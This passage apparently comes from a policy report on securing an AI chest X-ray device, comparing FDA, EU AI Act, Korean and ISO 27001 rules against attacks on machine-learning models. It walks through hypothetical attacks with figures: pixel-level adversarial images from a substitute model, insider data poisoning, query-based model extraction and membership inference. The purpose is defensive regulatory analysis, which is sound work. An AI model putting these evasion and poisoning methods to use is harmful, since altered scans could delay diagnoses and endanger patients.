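However, Chase and colleagues also describe why existing practices may fall short. Engineers can't follow a neural network's decision step by step to find the cause of an error, as they can with ordinary code, so they can't be sure that a fix will always work. Chase and colleagues add that AI systems often give different outputs for the same input. This is a serious problem for many text generators but much less so for the example device, whose fixed weights should give an X-ray the same score each time. Its manufacturer can therefore repeat an adversarial test exactly, even if nobody can fully explain the result.

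Chase and colleagues discuss another advantage of fixed weights, which they call "locked mode". The manufacturer can test each version against the same set of images before releasing it. A device in "adaptive mode" keeps learning from new data after installation, so it could learn from poisoned images, and its behaviour could change from what the regulator reviewed.

Retraining a locked model raises a smaller version of the same problem, and the February guidance handles it badly. The FDA lists changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, including algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections the same. A retrained model seems to fit that description. When such a change needs a submission, the manufacturer can replace much of the usual security documentation with a short account of critical vulnerabilities. But new weights can make a model easier or harder to fool, and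 attack results for the old version don't show which. The FDA intends to consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer could still ask for new tests. Requiring those tests whenever the weights change would be safer.

### Europe and Korea

The EU's two medical device regulations also cover cybersecurity, but through their general safety requirements on information security and minimum IT measures rather than in a separate chapter. MDCG 2019-16, the guidance from the EU's national regulators, explains how to meet these requirements. Jung and Son report that the guidance treats a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as a possible source of harm, to be handled through ISO 14971.

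Europe relies on notified bodies, independent organisations that governments authorise to assess higher-risk devices, rather than a single agency like the FDA. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can generally declare compliance themselves. Jung and Son find that other European laws, on data protection and network security, add duties that MDCG guidance acknowledges but doesn't build into the device process. The EU's AI Act adds its own cybersecurity requirements for high-risk medical AI.

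Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety uses a checklist of requirements grouped under identification and authentication, control of use, system integrity, confidentiality, response to events, and availability. Applicants must justify leaving out any requirement they think doesn't apply. For AI devices, the ministry tells applicants to add or select suitable requirements, but according to Jung and Son, it doesn't specify any that are particular to AI.

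In January 2025 the ministry also published a guideline on generative AI in medical devices, in which it tells applicants to identify threats unique to the technology. However, the hazards that Jung and Son quote from it are false outputs, poor data, bias, changing behaviour and overconfident or poorly informed users. All of these can happen without an attacker, so a manufacturer could work carefully through them and never consider that someone might alter an image on purpose.

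### Threats that injure nobody

Jung and Son raise the main objection to relying on safety rules. ISO 14971 focuses on injuries and clinical performance, so a manufacturer may clearly identify a threat but give it low priority because it seems unlikely to hurt anyone. They warn that threats to AI which mainly affect information or system integrity could be dropped from the assessment before sale and come up again only once hospitals are using the device.

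The American approach addresses part of this objection. The FDA recommends a security risk assessment, separate from the safety assessment, that includes indirect harm to patients. A security team should therefore record that theft of the example device's weights could lead to a missed collapsed lung, and report this risk to the safety team.

Privacy risks are harder to fit under device safety rules. Membership inference, which reveals whether a patient's X-ray was in the training data, could embarrass the patient or lead to the loss of a job without affecting anyone's diagnosis. The FDA generally doesn't treat the loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on safety, and it leaves protecting that information to other laws, such as the health privacy law HIPAA. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the device reviewer and still have a serious privacy problem. An ISO 27001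 assessment would address that risk, because the standard covers confidentiality whether or not a breach could injure someone.

Jung and Son propose keeping safety and security assessments separate but running both within the ISO 13485 quality system. Safety and security teams would work in parallel during design, then share the processes for monitoring and correcting the product. The manufacturer would then keep track of a stolen model or a privacy leak even when the safety team had no reason to act. However, Jung and Son based the proposal on a comparison of documents and didn't test it in a company. It would also depend on regulators requiring the security assessment, which Jung and Son found that current rules don't consistently do.

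Even with better risk assessments, medical device safety rules would not cover every fraud. If an insurer used a melanoma model only to decide which claims to pay, the model would probably not be a medical device in US law, because its purpose would be administrative. Section 524B and ISO 14971 would then not apply if a dishonest dermatologist sent it adversarial photographs, even though patients might lose healthy skin to unnecessary operations. If the insurer bought a model that the FDA had authorised for diagnosis, the manufacturer's safety file might cover adversarial images sent by intruders but not by the doctors who use the model. The FDA tells manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a reviewer could ask about a doctor who benefits from a wrong answer, but the file would include this fraud only if someone had thought of it as a use of the device.

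## The view that machine-learning components need security requirements of their own

Some specialists conclude that regulators need to set security requirements for the model itself, because other security measures can leave it open to attack. Suppose the manufacturer of the example device holds an ISO 27001 certificate and has satisfied the FDA. Its engineers have installed every software update, only approved users can log in, and the program has no known bugs. An attacker can still stop the alert by changing each pixel of the man's X-ray by two grey levels.

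Programmers can usually patch an ordinary security flaw, but a model that adversarial images can fool may have no faulty code to correct. Its developers trained it correctly, and it performs well on real hospital X-rays. The weights that let it recognise a collapsed lung also determine which tiny changes to an image will make it miss one.

The argument for separate security requirements is strongest when attackers don't need to break into a system, as with the dishonest dermatologist. If the insurer can't verify that a photograph is unaltered, preventing fraud depends largely on how hard the model is to fool.

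### The model and the system around it

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, examined this reasoning while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. In *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues argue that ordinary cybersecurity is necessary for AI systems but doesn't address every weakness of a model. They recommend assessing the security risks of the whole system, identifying which component each risk affects, and combining established controls with ones made for AI.

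However, they don't go as far as the strongest supporters of this view. They read the draft law's cybersecurity requirement as applying to the complete AI system and not directly to the model inside it, so a developer could use a fragile model if the rest of the system made up for its weakness. They also warn that nobody yet knows how to secure some kinds of model well enough for high-risk uses without protections elsewhere in the system.

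This seems right for the example device, where signed images and a radiologist who reads every X-ray would limit what an attacker could achieve. A program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician has fewer safeguards, so more depends on the model. A regulator would still need to know how fragile that model is before judging whether the other safeguards are enough.

### What Article 15 requires

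The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, turns this idea into law. Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk AI system (for a medical device, normally its manufacturer) must ensure that the system has an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life.

The provider must state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy achieved and the metrics used to measure it. Robustness in this article means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by having a backup. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs distort what it learns next.

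Cybersecurity means resisting attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how the system is used, what it reports or how well it works. Article 15(5) names five AI-specific problems:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, in which someone manipulates pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, or model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks, which include model extraction and inversion;
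- model flaws.

Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but the Act puts accidents such as scanner noise under robustness and attacks such as PGD under cybersecurity.

The article sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on how far an attack may reduce it. The article also seems to cover intruders more clearly than fraudsters. A dermatologist who submits an altered photograph through the normal channel is not obviously an unauthorised third party, although a court might decide that permission to submit photographs doesn't extend to altered ones.

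The insurer's model may not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act in any case. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists pricing and risk assessment in health insurance among the high-risk uses, but deciding whether to pay a private insurer's claim is a different task. The Act also covers public bodies that use AI to decide who is eligible for health care, so a public insurer's model might count as high-risk.

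### Which devices count as high-risk, and from when

According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), an AI medical tool is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law requires a notified body to assess it. The example device would meet both conditions. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that software giving information for diagnosis or treatment is currently in at least class IIa, which requires assessment by a notified body.

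The duties for AI in medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. They were due in August 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. As Legal 500 points out, the new date applies whether or not the supporting standards are ready.

A device already on the market by that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the manufacturer starts selling the example device in 2027, it could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting Article 15. Retraining the model could make it easier to fool, but it is debatable whether new weights alone count as a significant design change.

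MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers that the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board issued in June 2025, explains how the AI Act and the device regulations apply together. A manufacturer must comply with both, but can put the evidence in one technical file and have it checked in one assessment by a notified body. High-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher class under device law. The device regulations already require protection against unauthorised access, and the AI Act adds a requirement to protect against the attacks named in Article 15. The document predates the Omnibus, so its timetable is out of date.

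### The attempt to move devices out of the Act

The Commission has proposed moving the device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, identifies the proposal as COM(2025) 1023, published on 16 December 2025. Article 15 applies directly to high-risk products under Section A. For those under Section B, the Commission only has to take the article into account when it writes further rules under the product's own law.

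The Omnibus negotiators left medical devices in Section A. The law firm Taylor Wessing regards their agreement of 7 May 2026 as settling that AI medical devices can be high-risk. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the trade association for device makers, complains that industrial AI won an exemption while medical devices did not, and says it had wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone.

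The December proposal is still under consideration, however, because it belongs to a separate reform of device law. Oliver Várhelyi, the EU's health commissioner, said the reform would bring all the AI rules into device law, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate*. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission to write rules for AI devices through delegated acts, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The reform still has to become law.

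In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), Germany's TÜV association objects to taking medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members test products and certify companies, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The effect of removing them on security would depend on the delegated acts. The Commission could copy Article 15 into those acts and add clinical detail that a general AI law lacks, or it could write weaker requirements.

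Another part of the reform could also reduce the number of high-risk devices. AboutPharma reports that software guiding care in non-serious situations would move to class I, which requires no notified body. Such software would no longer meet the second condition for high-risk status. The example device would probably stay in a higher class, because a collapsed lung can kill.

### The standards meant to supply the detail

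A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has cited in its *Official Journal* for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline, and only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. That standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, so a manufacturer still has to show separately that its model meets Article 15.

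The standard for Article 15(5), *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft. It comes from CEN-CENELEC's joint AI committee, JTC 21, and was open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC plan to publish the final version on 12 January 2027. It would give a presumption of conformity only after the EU had cited it.

The draft sets out a sequence of work for the developer. The manufacturer of the example device would describe where and how hospitals use it, list what needs protection, and identify the model's weaknesses and the threats to it. It would then decide which risks matter, choose measures, test them and document the results. The draft has separate sections on data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, each divided into the five kinds of measure in Article 15. Against evasion, the manufacturer might:

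| Kind of measure | Possible measure for the example device |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Reject X-rays without a valid signature from the X-ray machine |
| Detect | Compare scores before and after adding noise |
| Respond | Mark a suspicious X-ray "not analysed" and warn staff |
| Resolve | Find how the intruder got in and replace the weak model |
| Control | Make sure a radiologist reads every X-ray within a fixed time |

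These examples don't come from the draft. In the draft, "control" has a narrower meaning than in ISO 27001: limiting the consequences of an attack over time.

The part on testing is the closest to what supporters of this view want. It has sections on when in a product's life to test, what the attacker is assumed to know, resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing and acceptance criteria. But the whole part is about four pages long, and the acceptance criteria share a page with several other headings, so they can hardly include pass marks for every kind of AI product. DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026) confirms that the document is not specific to any sector.

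CEN-CENELEC also acknowledge in the draft that nobody can eliminate all the risks. They leave conventional cybersecurity to other standards and recommend that developers include AI in their information security management system. When a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while the field is changing, but a manufacturer could use it to avoid an expensive test.

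Their definition of an adversarial example covers only inputs with a "small perturbation", so a conspicuous patch or a line of text on an X-ray might fall outside it. Their definition of model evasion is broader and would include both. A tester who used only the narrower definition would follow the research rule that Gilmer and colleagues criticised.

Such problems may remain in the first edition even if people pointed them out during the consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that AI standards can skip the formal vote if the response to the consultation is positive. The committee then deals with comments in the next version.

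ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has already finished a more general standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, with 13 principles covering design, development, deployment, maintenance and disposal. Developers must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, keep track of their data and models, and test security before release. ETSI also wants them to treat a major update as a new version and test it again, which would help with retrained imaging models. But the standard sets no clinical pass mark and is not harmonised under the AI Act.

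### What a pass mark would have to state

The main objection to this view is that nobody has agreed how robust a clinical model should be. Bezombes and colleagues noted in 2023 that existing standards seemed to lack measures of robustness. There has been some progress since. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists the ISO/IEC 24029 series on assessing neural networks and a European draft on evaluating computer vision. Even with a way to measure robustness, a manufacturer still needs to know what result is good enough for a task such as detecting a collapsed lung.

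Without an attack, the example device has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it triggers an alert for 90% of collapsed lungs. A security requirement might be that sensitivity on 1,000 X-rays showing a collapsed lung falls by no more than five percentage points when an attacker knows the model's weights and can change each pixel by at most one grey level.

The result depends heavily on each part of that sentence. The table below uses the linear model from earlier in the report and a substitute model whose weights have the same sign as the target's at 75% of the pixels. The alert counts are invented.

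| Attacker's knowledge | Largest change per pixel | Fall in *z* | Alerts per 1,000 collapsed lungs | Loss of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 0 | 900 | None |
| Substitute model only | 1 grey level | 0.51 | 870 | 3 points |
| Substitute model only | 2 grey levels | 1.03 | 820 | 8 points |
| Full knowledge | 1 grey level | 1.03 | 820 | 8 points |
| Full knowledge | 2 grey levels | 2.06 | 600 | 30 points |

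This model passes only against the weakest attack if the permitted loss is five points, but against all except the strongest if it is ten. A manufacturer's report that its model "passed adversarial testing" is therefore of little use to a hospital unless the manufacturer also states the permitted loss and the attacks used.

The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms. Otherwise the manufacturer could meet the requirement more easily by lowering the alert threshold from 0.60 to 0.30. The man's altered X-ray, which scored 0.39, would then still trigger an alert. But the hospital would get 147 false alarms a week instead of 49, and the model would be as easy to manipulate as before.

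The number of test images also matters. If a test on 200 X-rays showed a loss of eight points, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 3.8 points either way, so the true loss could be below the permitted five. With 1,000 X-rays, the margin would shrink to about 1.7 points, and the loss would clearly exceed the limit.

Testers would also have to agree on details such as whether to alter the stored file or the smaller image fed to the model, and how many steps PGD may take. How large a loss to permit is still a clinical decision. Losing eight points of sensitivity matters much less where a radiologist sees every X-ray than in an autonomous screening program, so a standard for all sectors can't set one figure for both.

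Regulators have little to guide that decision. Jung and Son cite a review which found that device rules and standards make only general statements about including cybersecurity when weighing a device's benefits against its risks, and rarely offer a systematic method. Nobody knows how often attacks will occur, so a regulator can't easily compare the patients a stricter limit would protect with those a less accurate model would harm.

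### Testing before the limits are settled

Supporters reply that regulators can require the test now and set the pass mark later. Article 15 already requires providers to declare their accuracy results, although the Act sets no minimum. A manufacturer could likewise report how much sensitivity its model loses to attackers who have full knowledge of it and to those who have only a substitute model, for image changes of one, two and four grey levels. A notified body could then ask why one chest X-ray program loses 30 points when a competitor's loses only eight, and whether the safeguards around it justify the difference.

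This would work only if every manufacturer ran at least one common test. If each chose its own attack, the manufacturer that chose the weakest would look safest. But a common test is easy to prepare for, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that a good result against familiar attacks can mean little. Manufacturers should therefore also have to report an adaptive attack designed for their own product, even though those results would be harder to compare.

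Publishing the full test results could help attackers choose a target. If regulators followed Bortsova and colleagues' advice on confidentiality, the notified body could see the full results, while hospitals could receive the test conditions and the main figures.

The notified body would also need assessors able to judge the work. Bezombes and colleagues found a lack of standards for the skills and tools of people who assess AI systems. Whatever limit the regulator eventually sets, an assessor who doesn't know how an adaptive attack differs from an ordinary one could accept a test that proves very little.

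## Which machine-learning threats ISO 27001's controls cover and which they miss

Regulators need separate security requirements for models only where existing controls fail to stop the main attacks. The controls in ISO 27001's Annex A work well against people who should have no access to the images, the training data or the model. They do much less against people with authorized access, and none of them requires a model that is hard to fool.

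### The controls against each threat

The numbers in the table are Annex A control numbers. The last row applies to the example device if its manufacturer started from a network that another company had trained.

| Threat | Controls that bear on it | What they stop | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Access control (5.15, 8.3), monitoring (8.16), cryptography (8.24) | Outsiders who alter an image in storage or on the network | Images altered by someone with the right to submit them |
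| Poisoning | Access rights (5.18), supplier agreements (5.20), separate development systems (8.31), change management (8.32) | Intruders who change approved training images or weights | Bad images that an approved supplier or employee adds in the usual way |
| Model extraction | Access control (5.15, 8.3), cloud security (5.23), leak prevention (8.12), monitoring (8.16), cryptography (8.24) | Theft of the weights from a server or backup | Slow copying through permitted queries |
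| Model inversion | Access control (5.15, 8.3), privacy (5.34), data masking (8.11) | Strangers who try to query the model, and the exposure of patients' names | A permitted user who works out whether a patient's X-ray was in the training data |
| Compromised third-party model | Supplier and supply-chain controls (5.19 to 5.22), technical vulnerabilities (8.8), cryptography (8.24), security testing (8.29) | Model files changed after the supplier signed them, and known flaws in the software that loads them | A model that was already poisoned when the supplier signed it |

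Threat intelligence (5.7) and the controls on secure development (8.25 to 8.28) help against every threat in the table, but they don't stop any attack by themselves. With these controls in place, the manufacturer's engineers should learn about adversarial images and have a point in the project at which to plan for them.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, has probably made the most detailed public comparison of attacks on AI with ISO's controls. Its *2. Input threats* describes six general defences against hostile inputs and finds that ISO/IEC 27002 fully covers two of them, access control and monitoring. However, the monitoring control doesn't specify which patterns of use suggest an attack on a model. OWASP found no ISO control for the other four: limiting how often someone can query a model, spotting unusual inputs, spotting suspicious series of inputs, and hiding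 how confident the model is.

These omissions matter less for the example device, which already hides its confidence, than for a model that strangers can query online. Query limits slow down attackers who experiment on the target. OWASP calculates that an attack needing 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query a minute. But an attacker with a substitute model may not need to query the target at all. A strict limit could also be dangerous if it delayed X-rays after a major accident, and OWASP makes an exception for medical triage. Checks for unusual inputs often miss evasion attacks because attackers design adversarial images to resemble normal ones.

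To protect against poisoning, ISO 27001's controls have to work in the development environment. Most software companies keep real customer data on the live system and give their developers invented data, but a team that trains an imaging model needs real X-rays, so its most sensitive data is in development. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* therefore rates the control on separate development systems (8.31) as only partial cover and recommends further barriers inside that environment.

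That page also states that ISO 27001 doesn't explicitly cover the security of the development environment. This seems too strong, since Annex A has several controls on development. But the page is right that the manufacturer has to add its training images, weights and technical documents to its list of assets, or nobody will apply the controls to them.

Access control and encryption protect a model's weights as they would any trade secret. Copying a model through queries is harder to stop because each query looks like ordinary use. The attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, described earlier, took 800 queries. If the manufacturer sold the example model as a cloud service, someone with a hospital's login could hide 50 extra queries a week among the hospital's usual 1,000 and reach 800 in 16 weeks.

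Membership inference may be even quicker, as OWASP estimates that an attacker interested in one known person may need only a single query, because the model tends to be unusually confident about images it was trained on. Monitoring is unlikely to detect a single query. Masking names helps if an attacker reconstructs a training image, but not if they already have the patient's X-ray and only want to know whether the manufacturer trained the model on it. Rounding or hiding the model's confidence score makes this attack less reliable. However, OWASP accepts that some medical software has to show the score, and warns that hiding it doesn't stop every version of the attack.

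OWASP points out that when a third-party model is digitally signed, the signature check has to cover every file the model needs. Otherwise, someone could spoil the scores by altering only the settings for shrinking each X-ray, leaving the weights intact. A supplier can also sign a poisoned model without knowing it. Some large collections of training photographs, such as LAION-400M, are lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can later replace the picture there. A network poisoned this way could end up in a medical product with its signature still valid.

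### Where the published mappings disagree

Advisera lists eleven controls without mentioning any gaps. The list omits the controls on threat intelligence, technical vulnerabilities, monitoring, cryptography and security testing, all of which are relevant to these attacks. Advisera and OWASP both recommend the control on secure development (8.25), but OWASP's *1. General controls* points out that ISO/IEC 27002 describes this large subject in one page.

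OWASP also judges that the processes in the ISO 27000 family "fully" cover AI systems, provided the organisation considers attacks during development, attacks through inputs and conventional attacks on the running system. Bezombes and colleagues are more doubtful, partly because of the gap they found in tracing data and model components. The two disagree less than they appear to, because OWASP assesses the process for finding and treating risks, whereas Bezombes and colleagues looked for specific methods. A manufacturer therefore can't cite OWASP's judgement as evidence that its model resists attack.

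OWASP's statement that ISO/IEC standards don't yet cover the detection of adversarial inputs is probably out of date. ISO/IEC 27090 now gives advice on evasion, although it adds no controls to ISO 27001's Annex A. If OWASP and ISO/IEC 27090 agree, they don't independently confirm each other. According to OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview*, OWASP contributed 70 pages to that standard and another 70 to the draft European standard prEN 18282.

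### An X-ray altered in the PACS

Suppose an intruder steals a hospital employee's password, logs in to the PACS and alters the man's X-ray before the PACS forwards it to the example device. The change would lower the score from 0.83 to 0.39 and prevent the alert.

Several controls in the hospital's information security management system could prevent this. A second login step (8.5) makes the password useless by itself. Access rights (5.18 and 8.3) can let staff add and view images but not overwrite stored ones, so most stolen accounts couldn't make the change, though an administrator's still could.

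The remaining protection is cryptography (8.24). If the X-ray machine signed the image, the program can detect the change and mark the X-ray "not analysed". The X-ray then waits in the ordinary queue, but staff receive a warning and can resend the original from the X-ray machine.

This works only if the hospital and the program's manufacturer both act. The hospital has to buy X-ray machines that sign images. It also has to protect the signing keys and make sure the PACS doesn't break the signatures by compressing the images. The manufacturer has to make the program check the signatures. An auditor at the hospital wouldn't normally test the program, and an auditor at the manufacturer wouldn't normally visit the hospital, so both organisations could hold certificates even if the program never checked a signature. The hospital can avoid this by making the check a condition of purchase, under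 the control on supplier agreements (5.20).

### An X-ray altered before anyone signs it

A private clinic might take chest X-rays, send them to the hospital's radiologists and charge patients extra for a quick report. If the manager noticed that the radiologists read flagged X-rays first, the clinic could alter some healthy patients' X-rays to trigger alerts.

One of these X-rays starts with a *z* of −0.5, which gives a score of 0.38. The clinic has no copy of the model, so it uses a substitute whose weights have the same sign as the target's at 75% of the pixels. In the linear model, changing each pixel by two grey levels raises *z* by 1.03, to 0.53, and the score to 0.63, just above the threshold of 0.60. The clinic's computer then signs the altered file with the clinic's key and sends it to the hospital.

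Every integrity check passes. The signature is valid because nobody has changed the file since the clinic signed it. The encrypted connection delivers it intact, the clinic is on the list of approved senders, and the log shows an ordinary delivery. The program's weights and threshold are unchanged, yet it flags a healthy lung. If 40 altered X-rays a week triggered alerts, the radiologist would get 107 alerts a week instead of 67, and only 18 of the 107 would be real. The man with chest pain might then wait behind several healthy patients.

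The hospital could prevent this by accepting only images that the X-ray machine has signed with a key the clinic can't use, if the clinic's machine supports this. It could also use the monitoring control to compare false-alarm rates between senders. About 5% of X-rays without a collapsed lung normally trigger an alert, so a clinic that sent 100 of them and caused 40 false alarms would stand out in the first week, but one that altered a single X-ray a week would not. Bezombes and colleagues similarly expect accuracy figures to reveal attacks on a massive scale better than specific ones.

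Some safeguards work even if nobody notices the attack, as ISO27001security points out in its commentary on ISO/IEC 27090. For instance, a rule that a radiologist must read every chest X-ray within an hour would limit the harm to the man. Annex A contains neither this rule nor the comparison of senders, so the hospital would have to think of them itself.

### Six gaps, and whether an organisation can close them

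An auditor must object when an organisation breaks a requirement of the standard or one of its own rules. When the standard leaves a decision to the organisation, the auditor can question the reasoning but can't impose a better decision.

| Gap | Can a careful organisation close it within the standard? | Must an auditor object if it doesn't? |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate's scope may exclude the product | Yes, by widening the scope | No, if the certificate describes the scope accurately |
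| The standard protects information, not a model's behaviour | Yes, by treating correct output as something to protect | Probably not |
| The organisation need not rate consequences as harm to patients | Yes, by changing its rating rules | Only if it breaks its own rules or neglects a legal duty |
| A model's weakness has no patch | Partly, with safeguards around the model | Only if it has no process for known weaknesses |
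| The testing controls set no limit for robustness | Yes, by setting its own | Only if it ignores the limit it has set |
| Poisoned data can arrive through authorised routes | Partly, with checks on the images | Only if it skips checks it has promised |

To bring the product into scope, the manufacturer would include the staff who design, train, test and update the model, and the servers they use. The copy at the hospital would still fall under the hospital's own management system, so the manufacturer would also have to consider how the two systems connect. An auditor can't object to a scope just because it is narrow, but should object if it is misleading, for example if "development of medical software" leaves out the servers used to train the models.

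How well ISO 27001 covers the device's behaviour depends partly on how people read the word "integrity". A management system under the standard preserves the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information (ISO/IEC, 2022). In the clinic's fraud, nobody changes the weights or the signed file, so the manufacturer could conclude that no information has lost its integrity. But ISO's vocabulary defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, and the device's score is also information, so on that reading a wrong score is a loss of integrity.

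OWASP avoids the argument by including "intended model behaviour" among the assets to protect. An auditor could hardly require a manufacturer to do the same. But if a maker of AI devices claimed to collect threat intelligence and had never considered adversarial images, it would struggle to explain the omission, especially now that ISO/IEC 27090 covers evasion.

A less obvious problem is that the scoring can leave a potentially fatal risk untreated. In the invented risk table from the section on ISO 27001, the manufacturer gave an altered X-ray a likelihood of 1 and consequences of 4, and it acted only on scores above 6. Raising the consequences to 5, because the man could die, would raise the score only to 5. Under these rules, the manufacturer would never treat a risk with a likelihood of 1, however many patients it could kill.

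A careful manufacturer would treat any risk of serious injury whatever its score, or would rate how easy the attack is to carry out, as the FDA advises. It could also use AAMI CR515, which, according to Hogan Lovells, ties the assessment of machine-learning threats to patient safety. Under ISO 27001, the organisation chooses its own rating rules, so an auditor would have to object only if the manufacturer applied them inconsistently or neglected a legal duty, such as one under device law.

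The control on technical vulnerabilities (8.8) works best for flaws that can be fixed, but it requires appropriate measures, which need not include a patch. The manufacturer can therefore keep the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input on its list of vulnerabilities permanently, record the safeguards around the model, and repeat the attack tests whenever it changes the weights.

It is less clear who has to do this, because the control concerns the systems an organisation uses. The hospital uses the model but can't retrain it, while the manufacturer can retrain it but may not count it among the systems it uses. Either could close part of the gap voluntarily. An auditor would have to object if an organisation had adopted the control but had no process for known weaknesses, but not merely because the model was still easy to fool.

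The lack of a robustness limit matters because nobody can test every input. If an attacker can raise or lower each pixel of a 512 × 512 X-ray by one grey level, or leave it alone, the number of possible images has about 125,000 digits. A tester therefore has to search for the harmful ones with an attack such as PGD. The control on security testing (8.29) requires tests during development but lets the organisation choose the method and the limit.

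If the manufacturer adopted the previous section's example limit, a loss of at most five percentage points of sensitivity, an auditor would have to object if it released a version that failed the test and gave no justification. This gives manufacturers an incentive to set vague limits, which leave the auditor less to criticise. A limit set by someone else would avoid the problem, but existing documents offer little help. OWASP's *2. Threats through use*, an older version of its guidance, notes that the ISO/IEC report on neural network robustness (TR 24029) doesn't explicitly discuss adversarial inputs. CEN-CENELEC promise that prEN 18282 will contain "objective criteria" for judging whether a security measure achieves its goal, but it probably won't give a figure for any particular product.

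Poisoned data is difficult to keep out when it comes from a supplier with a valid contract or an employee with the right password. Encryption then protects the bad images as carefully as the good ones. In the invented risk table, the manufacturer planned to record each image's source and check samples, but sampling is weaker than it sounds. In the hypothetical case described earlier, an insider slipped 250 poisoned images into a training set of a million. If radiologists re-read 500 images chosen at random, the chance that none of the 250 is among them is

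(1 − 250/1,000,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88

Reviewers would have to re-read about 12,000 images for a 95% chance of including even one poisoned image. They might still not recognise it, because a poisoned image can look normal and have the correct label. Dividing duties (control 5.3), so that nobody can both add and approve training images, would cost less and make it harder for a lone insider to poison the data, but it wouldn't stop a supplier from doing so. An auditor would have to object if the manufacturer had skipped checks it promised, but would have no rule to cite if the manufacturer had promised to check 500 images and had checked them all.

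## Whether an attack would be noticed and reported

Some attacks will get past the safeguards, and a hospital can respond only to those it notices. Suppose an intruder has altered the chest X-ray of the man with chest pain in the PACS, so that it scores 0.39 instead of 0.83 and no alert goes out. The radiologist reaches the image 40 minutes later in the ordinary queue, sees the collapsed lung and phones the emergency department, and the man recovers. Everyone involved would probably conclude that the program had made an ordinary error.

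Nothing on the device would suggest an attack. The program read a valid file and computed a score without a software error, and it misses about two of 20 collapsed lungs even in an ordinary week.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary miss

An investigator would need the original image from the X-ray machine, or at least a hash computed at capture. They would also need the file the program received, the score it gave, and the exact version of the model, with its weights, threshold and settings for shrinking the image. Because the weights are fixed, running that version on the received file should give 0.39 again, while running it on the original should give 0.83. The comparison could come out in several ways:

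| Do the received pixels match the hash from capture? | Does the stored model give the same score again? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The image changed after capture |
| Yes | Yes | An ordinary error, or an alteration made before the hash |
| Yes | No | Someone changed the model or its settings, or the records are wrong |

A hash mismatch doesn't prove an attack. Correcting a misspelt name in the file header changes the hash of the whole file, so the X-ray machine should hash the pixels separately. Lossy compression also changes the pixel hash, so the investigator can compress the original in the same way and score it again. If the compressed copy still scores about 0.83, compression didn't hide the collapsed lung.

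When the hash matches, the records can't distinguish an honest error from deliberate tampering by a clinic before the image was hashed. The technical detectors described earlier might raise suspicion, but a clinic that knew about them could take them into account when altering the image.

These records are also easy to lose. If an intruder overwrites the X-ray in the PACS, only the altered version remains there. The X-ray machine may delete its own copy once its disk is full, and the program may discard each image after scoring it. The hospital has the PACS logs and the manufacturer has the old weights, so neither can do the whole comparison alone. Although the FDA includes event detection and logging among its categories of security control, a log built for conventional break-ins might record failed logins and software errors but not the program's scores.

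### What performance monitoring can show

A hospital can monitor the program by comparing its alerts with the radiologists' reports, which works well against a large attack. With a normal miss rate of 10%, the program would flag 18 of 20 collapsed lungs in a week. If someone hid half of those 18, it would miss 11 of the 20. Without an attack, the chance of it missing at least 11 in any one week is less than one in a million.

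A single targeted patient is very different. One extra miss raises the week's total from two to three, and the program misses three or more in about 32% of ordinary weeks. A longer period doesn't help. In a year, the program would miss about 104 of 1,040 collapsed lungs, with a standard deviation of

√(1,040 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.7

Five targeted attacks would raise the expected total to 109, well within the normal variation. The total would look unusual only after about 20 attacks. A manufacturer that pooled the results of 100 such hospitals would expect about 10,400 misses a year and would be even less likely to notice the five attacks.

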